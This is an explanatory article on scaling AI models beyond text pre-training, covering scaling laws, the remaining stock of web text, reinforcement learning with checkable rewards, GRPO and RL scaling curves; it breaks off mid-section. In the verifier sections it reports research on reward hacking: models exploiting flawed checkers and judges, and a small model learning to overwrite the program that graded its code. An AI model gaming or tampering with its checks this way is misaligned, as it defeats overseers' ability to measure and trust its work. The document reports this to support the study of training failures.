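# Scaling AI beyond pre-training on text: reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, synthetic data and multimodal data

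## Why developers look beyond more text

Large language models are neural networks that generate text by predicting it one piece at a time. For several years, developers improved them mainly by scaling, or training larger networks on more human-written text. Developers are now putting more effort into three other ways of using computing power to improve models: reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, training on text written by models, and training on images, audio and video. They are doing so partly because scaling brings diminishing returns and partly because the supply of human-written text is limited.

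### What pre-training buys

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has had no further training in following instructions or solving problems.

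Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 1.92 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the correct token.

Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and estimate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. According to Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, the factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter for each token to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs.

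Those are the dimensions of Chinchilla, a model that Google DeepMind built to test a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted their final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text from the words before it. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. Together, these two terms are the excess loss, the only part that more compute can remove.

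Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer with a fixed training budget should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier models were trained on far too little text for their size. Chinchilla used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens, and beat it on a wide range of tasks. The 20-to-1 rule only minimises loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers now often go far above it on purpose, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards. This practice, called "overtraining", uses up text faster.

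If excess loss fell as compute to the power −0.05, using ten times the compute would reduce it by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the excess loss would take about a million times the compute.

The well-known exponent of 0.05 goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the whole loss, with no floor E. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the later literature and finds that nearly every fit of that kind gives an exponent near 0.05. Excess loss, the part above the floor, falls faster. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants support this. They imply an exponent of about 0.15 if a developer divides the budget well, so ten times the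 compute removes about 30% of the excess.

For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14, or 1.92. A run ten times as large would reach about 1.85, and the typical probability of the right token would rise from under 15% to under 16%. That is a small gain for ten times the money, but small differences in loss can matter a good deal. The same formula puts Gopher's loss only about 0.05 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla improved on Gopher by more than 7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The formula doesn't predict which abilities will improve.

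The constants are less certain than their reported precision suggests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the law to 240 of the original data points and got significantly different values for E and β. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Researchers also haven't agreed on a theory that explains the law. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

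### Three shapes of diminishing return

An axis of scaling is any input that a developer can keep increasing while expecting the model to keep improving, such as parameters, text, attempts at maths problems or hours of video. Every known axis has diminishing returns, but returns can diminish along at least three different curves, and which curve applies matters a lot when deciding whether to spend ten times more.

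Pre-training loss follows the first shape, a power law towards a floor. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss that remains above the floor. In the second shape, a benchmark score rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line that looks like steady progress, although each equal step takes ten times as much compute as the last. A score cannot exceed 100%, so the line must bend before it gets there. The third shape is an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens as it nears a limit that no amount of compute will pass. Researchers have fitted this shape to reinforcement learning.

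The numbers below are invented, to show the three side by side.

| Compute | Excess loss, power law (exponent 0.15) | Score, fixed gain per tenfold | Score, S-curve with asymptote 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 40 | 16 |
| 10× | 0.71 | 45 | 40 |
| 100× | 0.50 | 50 | 64 |
| 1,000× | 0.35 | 55 | 75 |
| 10,000× | 0.25 | 60 | 79 |

Over a short range, the middle of an S-curve looks very much like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a team with only two or three points on the curve can easily predict gains that never occur.

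Running out of data is a different problem from all three. The curves describe how much a developer gains from more of an input, but in a shortage there is no more to be had. In the Chinchilla law, a fixed supply of text holds the term B/D^β constant. Enlarging the network still helps for a while, but the loss cannot fall below E plus that constant. The two problems also call for different remedies, since a developer facing a power law can still pay for the next step along the curve.

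### How much human text is left

The standard estimate of how much text is on the web comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, revised in June 2024. The team estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in these figures, they calculated that the indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

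Much of that text is useless for training. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of the deduplicated text without much harm to performance. They then adjusted the estimate upwards by a factor of up to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once. The team's summary of the revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), gives the resulting effective stock as about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

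Comparing this stock with the demand for training text gives an estimate of when it will run out. At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens a run needs grows as the square root of its compute, so a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs would need about 400 trillion, roughly the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected a run of that size in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Overtraining, which means using more than 20 tokens per parameter, would bring the date forward to 2027 at five times that ratio and to 2025 at a hundred times. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at about ten times that ratio.

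The trend towards a shortage of text seems secure, but the date of 2028 is much less certain. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about 3% a year for web text, against a fourfold yearly increase in pre-training compute, and no plausible correction closes that gap. In 2022, Epoch projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Its revision moved the date to 2028, mainly because other researchers had meanwhile shown that well-filtered web pages can beat curated books and papers, and that repeating text does little harm. Another finding of that kind would move the date again. The estimate of demand also rests partly on inference, because developers of the largest models, including GPT-4, did not report how much text they used. The revision is still the usual reference, and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), dated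 September 2026, relies on it.

Paying people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing full-time for a year would produce about 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### What repeating text achieves

The easiest response to a shortage of text is to reuse the same text. One pass through the training data is called an epoch, and most early language models trained for only one. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how much further epochs help. For up to four epochs, repeated text helped almost as much as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained once on 178 billion different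 tokens.

Beyond that the value decays. In their formula, U unique tokens repeated R further times are worth

U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

fresh tokens, and the fitted constant R\* is about 15. Four epochs (R = 3) then count as 3.7 epochs' worth of new text, and sixteen as about 10.5. No amount of repetition gets past sixteen.

Under the formula, extra epochs eventually stop helping but never do harm. Kim and colleagues at Stanford later found that too many epochs make a model worse. They restricted themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and assumed unlimited compute. With standard settings, the loss eventually rose as they added epochs, and it also rose as they added parameters, because the models were overfitting, which means they memorised their training text and became worse at predicting other text.

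Two old techniques helped a great deal. The first, weight decay, constantly pulls parameters towards zero, which discourages memorisation. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily with model size, towards an asymptote of 3.43. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which lowered the asymptote to 3.34, and to 3.27 after retuning. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of the two. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit, so everyday use need not involve running several models.

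This is encouraging, but 200 million tokens is about one fifty-thousandth the size of the datasets that Villalobos and colleagues took as the largest of 2024. Kim and colleagues project from somewhat larger runs that the saving will persist, though they do so by extrapolating fitted curves across several orders of magnitude.

Chai and Xiong have since measured the value of a repeated token directly, by comparing each run with real runs on fresh text. In their main experiments, a token in its second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about four or five epochs at ordinary training lengths, and after about ten in heavily overtrained models. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended up worse than a single pass through the same text. With the amount of text fixed, larger models tolerated less repetition,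 and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion.

If that last trend continued to frontier scale, it would cast doubt on the factor of five in Epoch's estimate. It may well not apply there, since Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs barely changes when the supply of text grows along with the model, and all of their models are tiny by commercial standards. In the small experiments, repeating text for a few epochs consistently does almost no harm. But this would delay a shortage of text by perhaps only two years, because demand more than doubles every year.

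### Has pre-training stalled?

Some prominent researchers think the era of scaling is over. Transformer, a publication on AI, collects their views in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and says the field has now returned to an age of research, with bigger computers. Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, denies that scaling language models will ever lead to human-level AI, and has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build something else. Transformer itself disagrees, arguing that scaling works so well that there is little hard evidence it will stop soon.

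These people are partly addressing different questions. LeCun's claim is about what the approach can ultimately achieve, and it could be true even if loss kept falling exactly as the formula predicts. Sutskever's is about where the next gains will come from. Neither of the quoted remarks cites a loss curve that has flattened.

The case against a stall also has weaknesses. According to Epoch AI (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about ten-thousandfold in all. Companies presumably would not pay for this without some return. But spending does not measure results, and the figure does not separate pre-training from later stages. Until recently, as Wolfe notes, nearly all of that compute went into pre-training; reinforcement learning now takes a non-negligible share. Outsiders cannot tell how much each stage contributed to a new model's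 higher scores.

A proper test of the scaling law would compare the loss forecast from small runs with the actual loss of the finished large model. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023, and accurately predicted its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Without similar comparisons for the models of 2025 and 2026, there is no proof that the law has broken down at the frontier or that it still holds there.

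A weaker version of the sceptics' claim follows from the scaling law itself. Starting from Chinchilla, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.07, the second by 0.05 and the third by 0.03. Together they multiply the cost by a thousand. A developer can reasonably decide that a fourth isn't worth the money, even though progress hasn't stalled.

Growth in compute may also slow because of limits on chips, power and budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5 times a year, half the rate at which frontier training runs have grown. The largest runs can keep growing faster than chip sales only if they take a rising share of all chips, last longer or use the chips more efficiently. One forum commenter, in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, expects fairly quick growth until 2029–2031, after which the pace would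 depend mostly on the falling price of hardware. This is one person's guess, though the commenter explains the reasoning about power and budgets.

### The other axes

Villalobos and colleagues did not think a shortage of text would end progress. In their toy model, if text were limited to 300 trillion tokens, making networks larger could still improve performance as much as a hundredfold or so increase in compute, balanced between model size and data, before progress plateaued. Past that point, developers need either methods that learn more from each token or an input other than human text, for which there are three main candidates.

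In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so the scarce inputs become tasks and checks. Developers also use models to produce synthetic data by rewriting existing documents or composing new ones, and add it to pre-training alongside the originals. Multimodal training adds images, audio and video to the text, including recordings of things that nobody has described in words.

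## Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning (RL), every attempt the model makes needs a score, which researchers call a reward. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check of correctness. In the simplest case, a program extracts the final answer from the model's response and compares it with a stored reference answer:

reward = 1 if the extracted answer matches the reference, and 0 otherwise

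The checking procedure is called the verifier, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a model that has to add up the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the final answer in a box, where a short text search can find it. If the box contains 77, the reward is 1. The working doesn't affect the reward, so a model that reaches 77 through two mistakes that cancel out also gets a reward of 1.

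A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human preferences to score a whole response without a reference answer. Developers need one for requests such as "explain opportunity cost", where a good response should be clear and complete, and comparing it with a stored answer can't establish that. But the score only predicts what people would like. During training, a language model can find responses that score well but that people would not like. This is called reward hacking.

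A verifiable task can have more than one right answer. Lambert helped coin the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), which his team first planned to call "RL with ground truth rewards". The earlier name would have suited arithmetic, where each problem has one answer, but programmers can write a correct function in many ways, and a good set of tests accepts all of them.

### Kinds of verifier

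A program that compares answers character by character will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Better checkers convert both to a standard form first, but their typical mistake is still to reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. Rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer in maths, but they recognised only 86% to 93% of the correct ones on average. On general science questions, they recognised only 35% to 58%. Settings also matter a great deal, as four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

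For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. In Lambert's example, a function that computes Fibonacci numbers must return 55 for the tenth. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, because they cover only some possible inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 29%.

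Proof checkers such as Lean confirm that each step of a formal mathematical proof follows from the rules of logic. They come closest to a perfect verifier, but they confirm only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means the same as the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that found some statements so badly translated that they were vacuous, and others that nobody could prove.

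Developers can also ask another language model to compare a response with the reference answer. This helps when correct answers vary in wording, but it brings back some of the weaknesses of a reward model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same set accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

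### One update, step by step

An RL algorithm uses rewards to update the model. Most published work now uses group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

Suppose a model attempts one maths problem four times. It chooses each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the attempts differ. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The verifier gives one rollout a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0.

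GRPO then calculates an advantage for each rollout, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean here is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The successful rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

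Finally, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the successful rollout slightly more probable and those of the failed rollouts slightly less probable, in proportion to their advantages. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so the update reinforces an unnecessary step in the successful rollout as much as the step that solved the problem. This should largely average out over many thousands of rollouts, because useful steps appear more often in successful ones. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and often includes a penalty for diverging from an earlier copy of the model.

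The size of the push depends on how many of the four rollouts succeed:

| Successes out of four | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail. If all four rollouts succeed, the mean is 1, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all four fail. In both cases the formula would divide zero by zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator. These groups take as much compute to generate as any others, and they can be common. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 rollouts on that problem will contain no success. A popular variant called DAPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, therefore keeps only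 groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout.

A model learns most from problems of middling difficulty. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified version of GRPO with a perfect verifier. If p is the model's chance of solving a problem, the improvement from one update is proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5. The improvement is greatest when p is 50%, where it is nearly five times as large as at 10% and over a hundred times as large as at 1%. As a model improves, its old problems become too easy for it to learn much from, so developers have to find harder ones.

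The main alternative to GRPO is an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. To estimate whether an attempt went better than expected, PPO uses the critic's predictions, while GRPO uses the group mean. Doing without a critic saves memory but isn't always better. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control tasks and small language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few rollouts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew.

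### DeepSeek-R1

Researchers have rewarded language models for correct answers since at least 2022. According to Lambert, the first models to use the method successfully were OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025. OpenAI kept most of its method secret, but DeepSeek published a detailed account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to a base model. It skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual intermediate stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Each response received a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if not, plus a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Each update used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, so all 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million rollouts. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American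 high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also became much longer, and it re-examined its own reasoning more often, although the reward covered neither.

This was a remarkable result for such a simple reward, but R1-Zero started from a base model already trained on a great deal of maths and code. DeepSeek also acknowledges that some web pages in the pre-training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

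DeepSeek chose its tasks to suit its verifiers. The data for R1 included 26,000 maths problems with definite answers, but no proofs, because they were too hard to check. It also included 17,000 programming-contest problems with hidden tests and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. The company used little RL for larger software-engineering tasks, because the tests took so long to run that they slowed down training.

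DeepSeek also avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to hack them in large RL runs. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make the released model, R1, more useful, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and a second stage of RL, with reward models for general requests such as writing. It used those reward models only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

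### When the verifier is wrong

GRPO makes whatever the verifier accepts more likely, including its mistakes. Rad and colleagues worked out how much this matters if the mistakes are random. Let FN be the share of correct attempts that the verifier rejects (false negatives), and FP the share of wrong attempts that it accepts (false positives). A correct attempt then earns an average reward of 1 − FN, and a wrong attempt earns FP. GRPO compares attempts with each other, so the direction of learning depends on the difference:

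J = 1 − FN − FP

If J is positive, correct attempts still receive higher rewards on average and the model improves. If J is zero, the reward carries no information, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse. In this theory, random errors only slow learning. With J at 0.5, the model needs about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model as it trained on Python tasks. As predicted, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

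By this measure, the rule-based checker on MATH-500 has a J of about 0.90 and the model judge about 0.50. Both should work, though the judge should take longer.

In practice, the theory holds only roughly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30% of questions. In other experiments, random errors also lowered the final accuracy when the training budget was fixed, and false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J.

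Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, where J is zero, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, which seems to contradict the theory. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason, but one possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 55% of the benchmark, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Results that rely only on this model and this benchmark are therefore somewhat suspect.

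Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn the pattern. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Under GRPO, as soon as one rollout in a failing group contains the word, it gets a reward of 1 and a large positive advantage, so the word becomes more common in the next round. In a run with a language model as judge, 94% of responses ended up as little more than the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept.

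A flaw does far less harm if the model never learns to exploit it. Weak tests on a set of simple Python problems inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other problems unchanged. Gupta and Joshi therefore conclude that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. A verifier that is very rarely wrong can still ruin a training run if the model finds a pattern that the verifier wrongly accepts.

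Models that can edit files may also tamper with the verifier. When Phi-4-mini, a small model, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code, it learned to do so in 99.9% of attempts, and its real success rate fell to 1.2%.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small experiments. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. The experiments show how training can go wrong, but not how often it does in the largest commercial runs.

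### Code that passes its tests

Unit tests can work as intended without checking much of what makes code useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this gap in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, scored by automated tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written solutions without knowing who or what had written them.

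The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so their standards vary. Even after METR adjusted for this, the AI systems scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or didn't solve the problem, and the tests didn't detect this.

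METR doesn't claim that AI systems can't write acceptable code. The systems had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would, and METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and later models may well do better. METR also studied finished models, so its results don't show that training on unit tests causes bad code. But a reward based only on tests can't discourage messy code that passes them, because it gets the same score of 1 as tidy code.

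Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that the tests in a pull request often check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it examined, but that is a small sample.

### Tasks that are hard to repeat

A task can be easy to check and still be a poor fit for RL. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* why AI had improved more slowly at using a computer than at maths or code. It is usually obvious whether an agent has ordered the right item from an online shop, but he argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run it many times in parallel from an identical starting point.

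Code meets this condition easily. A developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project and run an agent in each one. Nobody can send a thousand agents through the checkout on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build replicas of common websites and applications instead, but Patel says this still takes a lot of human labour. He expects it to become much easier once AI systems can write accurate replicas themselves.

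Patel offers no measurements, and he mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual data in pre-training. But his condition fits the way GRPO works. Comparing four rollouts makes sense only if all four faced the same task. If one agent found the item in stock and another didn't, the difference in their rewards would be weak evidence of which acted better. PPO can avoid this problem because its critic can evaluate a single attempt, but it still needs a great many attempts. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would be impractical for any task that ties up a real website or customer.

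Replicas won't help with some of Patel's other examples, such as building a business or winning an election. The outcome may take years, and nobody can rerun an election to find out which decisions led to the win.

Scientific theories are even harder to check, because the right check may not exist when scientists need it. Ancient Greek astronomers rejected the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun, partly because the stars would then appear to shift over a year, and they saw no shift. The shift is real but tiny, and Friedrich Bessel first measured it in 1838. When Copernicus revived the idea in 1543, his model predicted the positions of the planets no better than Ptolemy's, which put the Earth at the centre. A program that scored theories by their fit to the data of the time would not have scored Copernicus's model higher than Ptolemy's.

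Later evidence can also change how scientists judge a whole way of reasoning. In 1846, astronomers discovered Neptune after Urbain Le Verrier worked out that an unseen planet must be disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist. In 1915, Einstein explained the irregularity with a new theory of gravity. Developers can still use RL to train models on parts of science that have quick checks, such as predicting a measurement already on record. For problems like choosing between Vulcan and a new theory of gravity, they have to hope that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over.

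## How performance rises with reinforcement-learning compute

If a task has a good automatic check, a developer can keep training a model on it for as long as the budget lasts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which several groups have measured, mostly with small models and maths problems.

### An S-curve with a ceiling

In the largest of these studies, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour of work by one AI chip. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems, and set aside 1,000 of the problems for testing. Every 100 updates, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and its score was the share of attempts that were correct. They described the results with an S-curve:

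R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL so far, R is the score, and R0 is the starting score. A is the asymptote, or ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

Suppose R0 is 0.2, A is 0.6 and B is 1. At the midpoint, the fraction of the gain achieved is 1/(1 + 1), or a half, so the score is 0.40. With ten times as much compute, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.1) and the score is 0.564. With a hundred times as much, the score is 0.596. The first tenfold increase adds about 16 points and the second adds about 3.

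To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, then let the run continue to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the predicted curve, which had a ceiling of 0.645. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a similar fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also successfully predicted scores up to 45,000.

This forecast is less impressive than it sounds, because the score hardly changed over the range it covered. According to the fitted constants, the 8-billion-parameter model had already made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% by 100,000. But the forecast did help to rule out a power law. When the team fitted one to the same points, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually gets every attempt right. Leaving out the earliest points changed that ceiling to 0.74, while the S-curve's ceiling stayed at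 0.645.

Well past the midpoint, the gap between the score and the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^−B, where C is compute. In the long training run, B was 1.7, so ten times the compute would close about 98% of the remaining gap. In pre-training, ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the excess loss. Scores and losses aren't directly comparable, but the difference matters for planning because an RL run with a fixed model, method and set of problems makes most of its possible gains fairly quickly. After that, the developer has to raise the ceiling to improve the score much further.

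### What raises the ceiling

One change that raised the fitted ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61, was computing the last layer of the network with more precise 32-bit numbers. Khatri and colleagues used 64 chips to generate rollouts and another 16 to update the model. The two groups ran different software, which gave slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update formula divides one of these probabilities by the other, so small mismatches can distort training. The more precise numbers reduced the mismatch.

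Replacing DAPO's formula for turning rewards into updates with a newer one, CISPO, also substantially raised the performance ceiling. DAPO and the method it is based on, GRPO, drop a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction. CISPO limits the weight of such a token, but the model still learns from it.

The team then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, no change moved the ceiling by more than 0.02, a difference the team treated as noise because three identical ScaleRL runs had given ceilings up to 0.015 apart. Going back to less precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still hurt Scout's performance. Going back to DAPO's formula mainly slowed learning, with B falling from 2.01 to 1.77.

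The rise in the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore depended on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic fixed a problem in the original setup that the other changes in ScaleRL largely avoided. The early experiments were also short. The original setup became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many rollouts were hitting the length limit, so its ceiling of 0.52 was extrapolated.

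Other choices, including how the program averages the loss over rollouts and scales the advantages, affected only speed. Sending each update to the rollout-generating chips immediately, instead of making them wait for a whole batch, greatly reduced idle time but barely changed the ceiling.

Larger changes to the training setup did raise ScaleRL's ceiling:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
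|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Rollout limit raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Batch size is the amount of data used for each update. By these constants, the standard run had made 79% of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the run with larger batches had made 21%. A team that compared the two at that point would have chosen the standard setting, even though its ceiling is lower.

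The higher ceiling for longer rollouts may partly come from extra inference compute, because a model with a limit of 32,000 tokens can also reason for longer during the test. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a higher score can reflect a higher ceiling, more efficient training or a change in how researchers measure the model.

### Test problems of the same kind

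The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the results don't show how well the model would do on problems from other collections. This is still a sensible way to study a training method, and researchers measure pre-training loss in much the same way, on unseen text of the same kind as the training text.

Khatri and colleagues also tested their models on other benchmarks, and scores on the 2024 AIME generally rose along with scores on the 1,000 test problems. With small batches, however, the models stopped improving on the other benchmarks while their scores on the test problems were still rising. A smooth S-curve on the test problems therefore may not show when performance elsewhere stops improving.

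The team trained one model on maths and code together. Scores in each subject followed their own S-curve, with a ceiling of 0.595 for maths and 0.615 for code. B was only 1.09 for code, about half its value for maths, so code scores approached their ceiling more gradually. This suggests the S-curve isn't specific to maths, but both subjects have quick, reliable checks, and the model trained on both.

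### Model size and repeated problems

The S-curve describes one model at a time. To see how the returns depend on size, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They trained on about 50,000 maths problems and tested on 500 others from the same source. Their formula describes the error rate L, which is 1 minus the score:

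log L = −k × log C + constant

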